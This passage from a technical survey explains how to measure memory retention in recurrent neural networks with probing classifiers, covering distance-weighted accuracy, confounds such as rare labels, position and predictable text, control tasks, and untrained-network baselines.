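If the test is meant to predict performance in an application, the weights should reflect that application. Hsieh and colleagues write that weights for input lengths should ideally follow the lengths that users supply. For a recurrent network, the equivalent would be the distances over which its task requires memory. For example, a network that has to match brackets four to six steps apart should be scored at those distances.

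It also helps to separate the general level of accuracy from the effect of distance. *100-LongBench* (2025) criticises long-context benchmarks for mixing a model's basic ability with its ability to handle length. In a test of retention, accuracy at distance 1 can serve as the baseline, and the drop from it at each longer distance measures the effect of distance. Network A starts at 1.00 and loses 50 percentage points, while network B starts at 0.80 and loses none. The baselines and drops together explain the reversal, which neither average can do alone.

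Different summaries can disagree about whether two models differ. Wang and Reid counted the words recoverable from their 80-word lists in two ways. The top-five count gave 7.5 words for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2, while the second method gave 18.7 and 18.6. Neither count measures how far back the recovered words were. An apparent trend across generations of Mamba disappeared once Wang and Reid read the same number of layers in each model, because summaries are comparable only if they cover the same set of readings.

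### What tilts the curve besides forgetting

Several other variables change with distance, and each can alter the slope of the accuracy curve. The slope alone is therefore not reliable evidence of how well a network remembers, although people often interpret a falling curve as forgetting and a rising one as unusually durable memory.

The first is position in the sequence. With seven tokens, the only pair at distance 6 is the first token and the last state, while the pairs at distance 1 cover nearly the whole sequence. Anything special about the first token therefore affects the long-distance end of the curve most. Airlangga and colleagues found one such effect when they started the recurrent state of a single layer from random values instead of zeros. Recall improved mainly in the middle of the list, and the curve became flatter. They suggested that starting from zero favours early items.

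Their second experiment changed distance while keeping position fixed. When they inserted random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell at all positions, but most for the recent items. The recent items' advantage therefore depended on being close to the question, while the first items were less sensitive to distance.

Morita's design separates position and distance more completely. He tested each item at every possible query time and plotted accuracy on a grid, with presentation time on one axis and query time on the other. Along a row, the item's position stays the same and only the distance changes. For the state space models, accuracy on the earliest items stayed high along the row unless the list was too long for the model, so their advantage came from their early position and not from the wait. Accuracy on the most recent items, however, was lowest when the query came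 right after the list, so recall of those items did improve with distance. Training a classifier for every pair of steps, as in the 2019 study, already provides the data for such a grid.

Sequence length can also distort the curve, because long distances occur only in long sequences. Suppose half the sequences have five tokens and half have nine, and that accuracy is 0.90 in the short ones and 0.80 in the long ones regardless of distance. Pooling the pairs gives an accuracy of 0.833 at distance 1, 0.817 at distance 4 and 0.80 from distance 5 onwards. The curve falls even though no token becomes harder to recover with distance. Weighting by distance gives long sequences even more influence on the average, since a nine-token sequence then counts six times as much as a five-token one, compared with 3.6 times in the unweighted average. Drawing a separate curve for each sequence length avoids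 the false decline.

There is also less data for long distances. If every pair of steps has its own classifier, the classifier for steps 1 and 7 can learn only from sequences of at least seven tokens. A classifier trained on fewer examples usually does worse on held-out sequences, which lowers the far end of the accuracy curve. If classifiers are scored on their own training data, the far end usually rises instead, because a classifier can fit a small sample more closely.

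Ballarin and colleagues worked out the upward error for memory capacity estimated from a single simulated sample. In their standardised setting, with N units, a sample of T time steps and a delay of τ, the leading term of the error is

N / (T − τ)

With 100 units and 1,000 time steps, the error is 0.11 at a delay of 100 and 0.20 at a delay of 500, where the true value may be practically zero. Summed over hundreds of delays, such errors can raise the estimate well above the theoretical maximum. Testing on held-out data largely removes this problem. Ceni and Gallicchio tested their readouts on 1,000 further time steps, where an output unrelated to the input would have an expected squared correlation of about 0.001. Over their 200 delays, that adds up to 0.2, far too little to explain a total of 89.4.

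One remedy is to give the classifiers for all distances the same number of training examples, even if this means discarding data at short distances. Another is to pool positions, as Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) did in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*. They trained one decoder for each layer and distance to predict which character the network had read that many steps earlier. Each decoder can use states from throughout the text, so the amount of data hardly shrinks with distance. They published the entire curve, overall and for each character. In a GRU trained on Shakespeare, recall declined continuously with distance, but the rate differed between characters, which an average over characters would have hidden. The state kept a comparatively strong record of "q", which the network predicted poorly, and a weaker one of "y", which it predicted well.

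### Error bars

The single pair at distance 6 has 6/56 of the weight in the distance-weighted score, compared with 1/21 in the unweighted score. An error in that pair's accuracy therefore affects the weighted score more than twice as much, and that accuracy is often the least reliable of the 21. Even if all 21 accuracies had independent errors of the same size, the weighted average would be only as precise as an unweighted average of 16 of them.

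The sampling error of an accuracy p measured on n independent examples is about √(p(1 − p)/n). Airlangga and colleagues used 50 sequences for each position, so an accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way, and a difference of ten points between neighbouring positions could easily be chance. The dip in general is more secure, since it recurred across list lengths and both types of statement. Morita's test sets contained 1,024 relevant queries for each cell of the grid, which reduces the interval to about 2.5 points either way.

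The 21 accuracies in both averages are not independent, because they come from the same sequences. A researcher can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole sequences at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the curve and both averages each time. The spread of the results gives the error bars.

Such error bars describe one trained network, so a claim about an architecture also needs several networks with different random starting weights. In Ceni and Gallicchio's comparison, the memory capacity of linear networks with unconstrained random weights averaged 49 over ten initialisations, with a standard deviation of 17, compared with 1.5 for the networks with orthogonal weights.

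### The near-equality in the 2019 study

Since the weighted and unweighted scores of Ulmer and colleagues hardly differed, the identity above implies that accuracy in their networks had little covariance with distance. This is weaker evidence of stable memory than it seems, because the commands were so short. In a seven-token command, if accuracy falls linearly with distance, a gap of two percentage points between the scores means that it falls by 2.4 points per step, or 12 points between distances 1 and 6. Many readers would call that decline forgetting, even though few would consider a two-point gap between the scores substantial.

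The range of the accuracies also limits the gap. For seven tokens, the gap can't exceed 0.56 times the standard deviation of accuracy across the classifiers. If every accuracy lies between 0.90 and 1.00, as can easily happen when nearly all labels are "no", the gap is at most 2.8 percentage points, whatever the shape of the curve.

The LSTMs with and without attention had similar weighted accuracy, but their curves could still be quite different. For example, Network A and a network with a flat accuracy of 0.75 have the same weighted score. Their unweighted scores are 0.833 and 0.75, though, and such a large difference is unlikely given the remark that weighted and unweighted scores hardly differed. Together, the two results suggest that both kinds of LSTM had similar overall accuracy and no steep linear trend.

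The weighted and unweighted averages do not rule out a difference confined to the longest distances. If accuracy at distance 6 alone were 20 points lower in the networks with attention, their weighted score would fall by 2.1 points and their unweighted score by only 1.0. A plot of accuracy against distance for each architecture would have been enough to check this, and the classifiers needed for it already existed.

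### Other meanings of "weighted accuracy"

Outside this small literature, "weighted accuracy" rarely refers to distance. *Classification Metrics*, the documentation for an R package, describes "weighted versions" of accuracy, precision, recall and other general measures. In many papers, the weights reflect how common each label is. Averaging the accuracies for each label, weighted by label frequency, gives ordinary accuracy, and weighting all labels equally gives balanced accuracy. Both measure a single classifier, whereas distance weighting combines the scores of many classifiers.

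Confusion is especially likely with the 2019 study because Ulmer and colleagues applied class weights while training each classifier and distance weights when averaging the finished classifiers' accuracies. The resulting score doesn't correct for rare labels, though a reader who sees only the phrase "weighed diagnostic classifier accuracy" could assume it does. If 90% of the labels are "no" at every distance, classifiers that always answer "no" score 0.90 on both the weighted and unweighted averages.

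## High accuracy without memory: rare tokens, predictable text and position

A classifier can score well without any information about the past. The simplest way is to always answer "no", which is usually correct when the target token is rare. A classifier can also guess the earlier token from the current one, or from how far the network has read. These shortcuts work just as well on held-out sequences, so splitting the data properly doesn't reveal them.

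### Rare tokens

Suppose a token appears at step t' in 5% of sequences. A classifier that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. A second classifier detects the token in 80% of the sequences that contain it and correctly answers "no" for 80% of the rest. Its accuracy is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.80

This is 15 points below the constant answer, although only the second classifier reads anything from the state.

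Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each label, puts the two in the right order. So does the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels when "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong ones, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

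In 1,000 sequences, the second classifier gives 40 correct and 190 wrong "yes" answers, and 760 correct and 10 wrong "no" answers.

| | Always "no" | 80% of each label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention, since the formula gives 0/0) | 0.31 |

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer the coefficient because it is high only if the classifier labels most examples of each class correctly and most of its "yes" and "no" answers are right. In the example, only 17% of the "yes" answers are right, which balanced accuracy does not reveal. But the coefficient also depends on how common the token is, and the same 80% rates give 0.6 when half the labels are "yes". *Mind your prevalence!* rewrites the coefficient in terms of the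 two rates and the token's frequency, which makes this dependence explicit. Chicco and colleagues advise against using the coefficient to compare classifiers tested on data with different label frequencies.

A retention curve compares scores at different distances, and tokens are more common at some positions than at others. A curve of Matthews correlations could therefore fall with distance just because the token becomes rarer, so balanced accuracy is the better main score. For classifiers with more than two labels, the equivalent is the average of the accuracies for each label, which *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes as accuracy recalculated as if all labels were equally common.

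Balanced accuracy is less precise when a token is rare. With 1,000 test sequences, the 80% detection rate is estimated from only 50 examples. The standard error is 2.9 points for balanced accuracy, compared with 1.3 for plain accuracy. If one label never occurs, as with "and" at the first step of a SCAN command, balanced accuracy is undefined, and researchers should leave that classifier out of any average.

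Class weighting explains how a classifier can be less accurate than always giving the same answer. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, missing a token that occurs in 5% of cases is penalized 19 times as heavily as a false alarm. If p is the probability that the token was present, given the state, the expected penalty is 19p for answering "no" and 1 − p for answering "yes". The classifier therefore minimizes its expected penalty by answering "yes" whenever p exceeds 5%. Without weights, the threshold is 50%.

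In the example, the token was present in 17% of the cases where the second classifier answers "yes" and 1.3% of those where it answers "no". A weighted classifier will use this signal if it detects it, and score 80%. An unweighted one will always answer "no", because 17% is less than half, and score 95%. Neither accuracy shows the information that both classifiers have access to.

Because Ulmer and colleagues combined class weights with plain accuracy and published no base rates, their scores are hard to interpret, whether high or low. If a state contained nothing about a token, inverse-frequency weights would make "always yes" and "always no" equally good during training, and test accuracy could fall anywhere between 5% and 95%. Accuracy below the base rate with balanced accuracy well above 50% is the typical sign of weighting. Accuracy close to the base rate with almost no "yes" answers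 suggests that the classifier has settled on "always no". Publishing the base rate and the accuracy for each label makes both patterns easy to spot.

### Predictable text

Balanced accuracy doesn't help if the earlier token is easy to guess from the current one. SCAN, introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), is a convenient example because its grammar is small enough to count every case. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) gives the full grammar. A command is one phrase, or two phrases joined by "and" or "after". Each phrase starts with "walk", "look", "run", "jump" or "turn". A direction can follow, alone or after "opposite" or "around", and the phrase can end with "twice" or "thrice". "Turn" always takes a direction. The grammar generates 20,910 commands.

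If all of these commands are equally likely, "left" and "right" are tied as the most common preceding word, and always guessing "left" is correct 11.7% of the time. Guessing the word that most often precedes the current word is correct 35.8% of the time and requires no memory of earlier words.

A binary classifier can do much better. Suppose it has to detect whether the previous word was "and". Every verb after the start of a command follows either "and" or "after", so the classifier can answer "yes" whenever the current word is one of these verbs. It then identifies every "and", and its only errors are the cases where the previous word was "after", which it would need memory to distinguish from "and". Its balanced accuracy is 95.7%.

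The commands in the 2019 experiment may have provided even stronger clues. They averaged 6.8 tokens. Under the grammar, that is the average for the longer commands that contain "turn left", while those that contain "jump" average 7.2. The caption that names the "left" version is therefore probably right, which would mean that every command in the test set contained "turn left". In such a set, any "walk" after the first step must begin the second phrase, so the first phrase must have begun with "turn left". A classifier could then infer the first two words with certainty from "walk" alone. "Turn" and "left" are also the two most common words in that set, so they were presumably among the five that the classifiers had to detect.

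Ordinary text is less rigid but still predictable. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to judge which of two words came first in a sentence, given the two words and a vector for the sentence. When the vector was the plain average of the sentence's word vectors, which is the same for every order of the words, classifiers still reached 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell by only about three points when they removed the sentence vector and supplied just the two words, because some words tend to come before others.

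The remedy is to train the same kind of classifier on the current token's embedding, the vector the network looks up for that token before it takes any context into account. The gain over this baseline is

gain = Perf(h_t) − Perf(e(x_t))

where e(x_t) is the embedding and Perf is the classifier's performance on held-out data. A high accuracy with a gain close to zero is the symptom of predictable text. The baseline can be strong. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, assigned each word its commonest grammatical tag and were right 71.6% of the time, with 1,327 tags to choose from. The equivalent for a memory test is to guess each word's commonest predecessor, which needs no classifier at all.

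Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured the gain over a context-free embedding for ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. Their classifiers identified the previous word, out of a vocabulary of 8,282, in 11.3% of cases from the embedding of the current word and 43.9% from the first LSTM layer, a gain of 33 points. For words two and three steps away, averaged over both directions, the gain was 14 and 7 points. Most of the accuracy in the first layer came from context. However, each ELMo layer combines an LSTM that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, so the classifier may have guessed the previous word from the words after the current one, rather than from memory. A baseline that contains only the current word cannot rule this out.

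### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline can also hide real memory. Suppose a state records only which connective the network read last, "and" or "after". A classifier that sees only this state can't tell whether "and" was the previous word or appeared several steps back. If it answers "yes" whenever the last connective was "and", its balanced accuracy on the SCAN question is 86.4%. The baseline classifier, which sees only the current word, scored 95.7%, so the gain is −9 points even though the state contains exactly the information that the current word lacks.

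Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this problem by giving the baseline to both classifiers. If B is the baseline vector, the first classifier receives B joined to the state, and the second receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The conditional gain is

Perf([B; h_t]) − Perf([B; 0])

In the example, the first classifier can answer "yes" when the current word is a verb and the last connective was "and". This rule is always correct, so the conditional gain is 4.3 points, all that the current word left unexplained.

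Hewitt and colleagues measured performance by log loss, which penalises a classifier according to how little probability it gave to the correct label. Let H_V(Y | B) be the lowest average log loss that any classifier of type V can achieve when it predicts the label Y from B. The conditional gain then estimates

H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h_t)

This is the information about Y that the state adds to B and that classifiers of type V can use. For linear classifiers, it can't be smaller than the simple gain, because a classifier that receives both vectors can ignore B. In practice, estimation error sometimes makes the measured value slightly smaller. For sentiment in the first layer of ELMo, Hewitt and colleagues obtained 0.17 bits with conditioning and 0.18 without.

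Conditioning changed the comparison between ELMo's two LSTM layers. For parts of speech, the simple gain fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional gain fell from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent decline arose because the identity of the current word was harder to read from the second layer. A comparison of memory between layers could go wrong in the same way. If the current token is hard to read from a layer, that layer will seem to retain less about any earlier token that the current one helps to predict.

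For distances greater than 1, B should contain the embeddings of all the tokens after t', because the state may have kept those tokens and a classifier can use them together to guess the target. In SCAN, for example, if the last two words are "opposite left", the word before them must be a verb. Words before t' can also help a classifier guess, so a complete baseline would include them too. A linear classifier may find clues that depend on combinations of words more easily in the state than in the separate embeddings. Part of the conditional gain would then still come from guessing. Repeating the comparison with a small non-linear classifier shows how much this matters.

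### Position

The number of tokens a network has read can also be predicted from some recurrent states. Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, trained LSTMs to read a sequence of fixed length and then name its middle token. In a network with 100 units and sequences of 300 tokens, a linear model predicted the step number from the memory cell almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. Two individual units had an R² above 0.9. Their values rose steadily until the target token arrived and then dropped to nearly zero. Counting helps with this task, so networks trained on other tasks may keep a less exact record. But length can be predicted even from a vector produced without a counter. Adi and colleagues used the average of a sentence's word vectors to predict which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into. Their accuracy was 45 to 65%, compared with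 a base rate of 20%, mainly because averages of more words tend to be shorter vectors.

Position matters when the target token is more common at some steps than at others. In SCAN, the previous word is "jump" in 6.4% of cases over all steps, but in 21% at step 2 and never at step 3, since the second word of a command can't be a verb. A single classifier trained on all steps can use this difference, but a separate classifier for each pair of steps can't, because all its examples have the same position. Base rates still differ between pairs.

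A researcher can check for this problem by training a classifier on the step number alone. If that classifier does about as well as the one trained on the state, position may explain the result. The researcher can also include the step number in B for conditional probing.

Another remedy is to shuffle the labels within each position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this for two Transformer language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. The models first solved questions from 25 reasoning tasks step by step in writing (chain of thought). The researchers then copied hidden states from these solutions, one at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. For each task, they trained a linear classifier to predict from a state whether copying it would produce the right answer. Copying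 states from early in a solution produced the right answer more often, so the classifier could have scored well from each state's position alone.

They balanced the labels for training but tested at the natural frequencies, where only 17% of states were successes for LLaMA and 28% for Qwen, so they reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 however rare successes are. The classifiers averaged 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

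As a control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained new classifiers. Each position kept its success rate, but a state's label was no longer related to its question. These classifiers averaged 0.552 and 0.532. The original scores were higher by 0.284 and 0.263, differences called selectivities, so position explains only a small part of them. Difficulty reading position from the states does not account for this result, because classifiers reached 0.615 and 0.599 when every state at a given position had the same random label, which made position the only useful clue.

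Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task in the main analysis, but positive selectivity did not always mean high accuracy. On a task about causal judgement, the classifier for Qwen scored 0.524, barely above chance, and its selectivity was 0.042 only because the control scored 0.482. Researchers should report both scores as well as the difference.

Both models are Transformers, and the labels in this study described the effect of copying a state instead of identifying an earlier token. The figures therefore don't measure memory in recurrent networks, but the same control works for those networks. For a classifier that recovers the token d steps back, the researcher would shuffle the labels across sequences separately at each step t. If accuracy is as high with the shuffled labels as with the originals, position alone can explain it. Shuffling only among states that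 share both their position and their current token would test whether these two clues together can explain the accuracy, provided that each group contains enough examples.

### Random sequences

If each token is an independent draw from the same distribution, neither position nor any other token helps to predict the one at t'. Apart from sampling error, a classifier can then beat the base rate on new sequences only if the state contains information about that token. But independence doesn't solve the problem of rare labels, so a multi-class classifier is still the safer choice.

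When Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence, accuracy on the word-order task fell to chance for the averaged vectors. It fell only slightly for LSTMs trained to reproduce their input, because they had been encoding the actual order of the words.

A network may also encode random input worse than usual because it has never seen anything like it. In the same study, shuffling lowered accuracy on all three tasks for skip-thought vectors, which come from a GRU trained to predict neighbouring sentences. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 76.5% for word order, from 79.7% to 76.4% for word content, and from 82.1% to 68.2% for sentence length. Word order accuracy could have dropped because the shuffled text lacked helpful regularities. Word content and length should depend much less on them, so Adi and colleagues concluded that this encoder was specialised for natural text.

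Random sequences also contain more information than real commands. Seven random SCAN words carry 26 bits, whereas 14.4 bits are enough to identify any command in the dataset. A network that has learned the grammar could therefore store every command and still fail to store random strings of the same length. A network trained on language may retain mainly the words it needs later, such as the subject of a sentence whose verb hasn't appeared. No word in a random string has that role, so the test can't show whether the network keeps such words.

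Training the network itself on random sequences causes another problem. Liu and colleagues trained LSTMs with 50 units on several kinds of data and tested all of them on random strings of rare words. Those trained on uniformly random tokens could recall the middle token of sequences of up to 10 tokens, and increasing the number of units to 800 didn't help. The limit was 160 tokens for those trained on English, and 20 for those trained on text with its words shuffled, which preserves only word frequencies. Liu and colleagues suggested that regularities in language give the network partial ways to reduce its training error, which it can build on to learn real recall. Poor memory in a network trained on random data may therefore reflect a failure to learn the task rather than a limit of the architecture.

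Experimenters can often keep the text natural and randomise only the target, as in the phone-book experiment with randomly assigned professions. SCAN allows this without changes to its commands. "Walk", "look", "run" and "jump" are interchangeable in the grammar, so a classifier identifying which of the four began a command can't exceed 25% accuracy using position or the other words. Anything above 25% on held-out commands from the full dataset must come from information about that verb in the network's state.

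## Separating what the state holds from what the classifier learns

Even when rare labels, predictable text and position can't explain a high score, much of it may come from what the classifier learned in its own training. Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to tag words with their parts of speech from the states of several LSTMs, including some with random, untrained weights. With all the labeled data, from a corpus of about 50,000 sentences, a classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on the first layer of an untrained LSTM and 96.7% on the first layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. With 1% of the data, the scores were 74.5% and 94.8%. Giving each word its most common tag in the smaller training set scored 81.8%, higher than the classifier scored on the untrained states.

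An untrained network's random weights contain no knowledge of grammar. Zhang and Bowman suggested that the network's states preserved the identities of neighbouring words, and that a classifier with enough examples could memorise which tags went with which combinations of words. On this account, the classifier learned the tagging itself from word identities that the network had merely passed along.

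Testing memory partly avoids the problem of a classifier learning the task itself. A classifier can learn the rules for parts of speech from examples, but however much it is trained, it can't identify the first word of a new random sequence unless the state contains information about that word. A flexible classifier can still extract information that the network itself could hardly use, and that information may be present even if training the network did nothing to put it there.

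### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a classifier can learn by itself. Their control task for parts of speech gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag for every occurrence, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. Because the tags follow no grammar, a classifier has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the classifier's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

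They tested this on the first LSTM layer of ELMo:

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the larger classifier's accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that the states encode grammar. Dropout, the usual method for restraining such classifiers, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

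Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first and second layers differently. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so classifiers trained on it rely less on memorised words.

If so, control accuracy depends on the states as well as on the classifier. Their own results support this. The same linear classifier scored 75.7% on the random tags with an untrained LSTM, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second (calculated as accuracy minus selectivity).

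Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) stated this objection explicitly in *Probing via Prompting*. They ran a control task on GPT-2, a Transformer language model, and on a copy with random weights. A linear classifier's control accuracy was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one, while a classifier with hidden layers scored 69.6% and 45.7%. If the control task measured only the classifier's own capacity, each classifier's score should have been the same on both models.

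They also compared a third method, which trains a sequence of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. It had the worst selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points compared with 24.4 and 40.8, but it did best by the random-model baseline because it learned the real tags least well from the random model. It scored 13.1% there, barely above the 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag, while the two classifiers scored 38.8% and 47.9%.

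### Why renaming tokens is no control

For token identity, the standard control task breaks down completely. The following argument is a deduction from its definition, not a published experimental result.

Suppose a classifier gives each token v a score s_v(h_t) and chooses the token with the highest score as its guess for x_{t'}. To build a control task, a researcher renames the tokens one-to-one, so that "jump" becomes "left", "left" becomes "twice", and so on. If π(v) is the new name of v, define a second classifier by

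s'_{π(v)}(h_t) = s_v(h_t)

The second classifier is the first with its outputs relabeled. It is right about the renamed tokens on exactly the states where the first was right about the originals. Ordinary training treats all output units alike, so it will find either classifier equally easily. Apart from chance variation in training, therefore,

selectivity = accuracy − accuracy = 0

This holds no matter how much the network stores. Accuracy on both tasks is 100% if the network retains every token and equals the base rate if it retains nothing.

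Part-of-speech tagging avoids the problem because the classifier only has to predict a word's grammatical category in the real task. In the control task, Hewitt and Liang note, it has to identify the word to give it the right random tag. Identifying the word is already the real task in a memory test, so high control accuracy is the result researchers hope for.

Other versions of the control don't help. If each token gets an independent random label, some tokens will share a label. A sufficiently flexible classifier can still map each token it identifies to its label, so it will do at least as well on the control. A linear classifier may do worse because it has to group unrelated tokens under one label, but the resulting selectivity measures that difficulty and is little evidence about memory. With binary classifiers, a random control might replace "was the token 'jump'?" with "was it 'jump',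 'left' or 'twice'?", which still requires the state to identify the token.

Attaching the random labels to the current token is no better. If a classifier recovered the current token every time and the token three steps back 60% of the time, selectivity at distance 3 would be −40 points, even though the state retains a good deal about the earlier token.

### Controls for token identity

An alternative is to pair each sequence's states with targets from another sequence. This resembles shuffling labels within each position, as described earlier, except that all of a sequence's targets come from the same partner. If nearly identical states appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can then identify the sequence and output the false label it learned in training, which raises held-out accuracy above the base rate. Otherwise, held-out accuracy should stay near the base rate, provided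 that position doesn't help to predict the token.

Accuracy on the mismatched training data measures how many arbitrary labels the classifier can memorise. If a classifier fits 95% of the mismatched training pairs, a 95% training score on the real pairs is little evidence that the network's states hold the information being tested.

A researcher can withhold combinations of token and position to test whether the classifier has learned a general way to read the token or a separate rule for each position, which mismatched pairs can't show. For example, the researcher might train a pooled classifier for distance 3 on "jump" at every step except step 4, then test it on sequences with "jump" at step 4. Success would suggest that the state encodes "jump" in much the same way wherever it occurs.

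If the classifier fails to recognize "jump" at step 4 after training without that combination, the result is harder to interpret than a success. The network may encode tokens differently at each step, or the classifier may have learned from the gap in the data that "jump" never occurs at step 4. Withholding two tokens reduces the second problem. If both "jump" and "run" are missing from step 4 in training, the researcher can test whether the classifier scores the correct one higher than the other. A learned bias against both should roughly cancel out, and guessing would be right half the time.

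### Untrained networks remember their input

Zhang and Bowman tested their explanation for the strong tagging results with a task very close to a memory test. A classifier received one LSTM hidden state and had to identify the word at a fixed offset. In "I love NLP", for example, an offset of −2 means recovering "I" from the state at "NLP". The targets were about 1,000 words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, and the classifier had one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

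The networks trained to translate, predict the next word, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce their input all did worse at this task than the untrained LSTMs. Zhang and Bowman published the accuracies at each offset only as plots. In both trained and untrained networks, the first layer was better for the immediate neighbours, while the second tended to be better for words further away. Untrained LSTMs with up to four layers showed the same pattern, with sharply peaked curves in the lower layers and flatter ones in the higher layers.

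Most of these encoders were bidirectional, with 500 units in each direction, so a classifier could use later words to help guess an earlier one, as with ELMo. But the untrained LSTMs had the same advantage, so it can't explain why they did better.

Research on echo state networks had already shown that random recurrent weights can preserve a long record of the input. Jaeger defined memory capacity for these networks in 2001, and Jaeger's *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* restates the main results. If u_t is a random input number and y_{k,t} is the output of the linear readout for a delay of k steps, the score described earlier is

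MC = Σ_{k=1}^{∞} r²(u_{t−k}, y_{k,t})

where r² is the squared correlation. For a network of N units with independent inputs,

MC ≤ N

The bound has a geometric proof. Past inputs scaled to a common variance can be treated as vectors of length 1, which are perpendicular because the inputs are uncorrelated. A linear readout can produce only combinations of the N units, which span at most N dimensions, so the r² for each input is the squared length of its vector's projection onto that space. Each perpendicular direction in the space adds at most 1 to the sum of r² over all past inputs, so the sum is at most N. The proof holds however the network got its weights.

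In theory, linear networks with random weights almost always reach the bound, but in practice they can fall well short. Jaeger measured a capacity of about 120 for a random linear network of 400 units and attributed the loss to accumulated rounding errors. His network with an almost unitary weight matrix, which rotates the state with little distortion, came close to 400. Ballarin and colleagues traced gaps between theory and measurement to numerical errors in the standard calculations, which can overestimate or underestimate the capacity, and developed more stable methods.

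Non-linearity also reduces capacity. Jaeger trained readouts on a 20-unit network with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. With input weights of ±0.1, the mean squared error at a delay of 16 steps was 0.040, about half the variance of the input. With weights of ±0.001, the error fell to 0.000034. Small inputs keep the units near zero, where their squashing function is almost linear.

Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs were probably in a similar range. They drew the initial weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 and set all biases to zero. If the 500-dimensional word embeddings had the same distribution, the input to a first-layer gate would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, which puts nearly all gate values within 0.04 of 0.5. An LSTM whose gate values barely change behaves much like a linear network in which each word's effect on the state fades as later words are read.

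Jaeger's bound extends to independent tokens. Identifying one of V possible tokens takes V − 1 numbers, so a linear readout from N units can perfectly reconstruct at most N/(V − 1) past tokens. With the 13 words of SCAN and the 128 units of the LSTMs in the 2019 study, the limit is ten words, more than the average command contains. An untrained LSTM may fall short of this limit, but a classifier doesn't need perfect reconstruction, because it only has to rank the right word first.

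### The untrained baseline

A recurrent network's architecture alone can make it retain earlier inputs, so researchers need to compare a trained network's retention curve with that of an untrained network. They build the same network with new random weights, run it on the same sequences and train the same kind of classifier with the same amount of data. Repeating this with several random initialisations shows how much the baseline varies.

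If the trained curve is higher, training has made the tokens easier to recover. Similar curves suggest that the architecture makes them recoverable, as it may have in the SCAN experiment. A lower trained curve, as in Zhang and Bowman's results, suggests that training discarded word identities or changed how the states encode them. This is plausible for a language model, which benefits from treating similar words alike and does not need to store every word separately.

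A lower curve doesn't prove that the information is gone. Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders without attention reproduced their input almost perfectly, with a perplexity between 1.0 and 1.2, where 1 is the minimum. Their decoders received only the encoder's final states, so those states must have preserved nearly the whole sentence. Yet neighbouring words were harder to recover from these autoencoders than from the untrained LSTMs. The missing information could have been in the memory cell, in the other layer or in a form that the classifier couldn't read.

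The baseline also depends on what the researcher randomises. Zhang and Bowman randomised everything, including the embeddings, while Hewitt and Liang put an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word representations. Random embeddings make all words about equally distinct, but trained embeddings often place words with similar meanings close together, where a classifier may confuse them. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates the effect of training the recurrent weights, while randomising everything tests the architecture as a whole.

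Initial gate values also affect how much a network remembers before training. Some implementations start the forget gate's bias at 1 instead of 0, which raises the gate from 0.5 to about 0.73. After ten steps, about 4% of the memory cell's content then remains instead of 0.1%, ignoring what the recurrent connections write back. Designers of state space models likewise choose the initial rates of decay. A baseline should use the same initialisation as the trained network, and the researcher should report it.

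### Measuring retention in bits

Accuracy counts only whether the top guess is right. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat the classifier as a way to estimate mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about a target that comes from knowing the state. For an earlier token x and a state h, this is

I(x; h) = H(x) − H(x | h)

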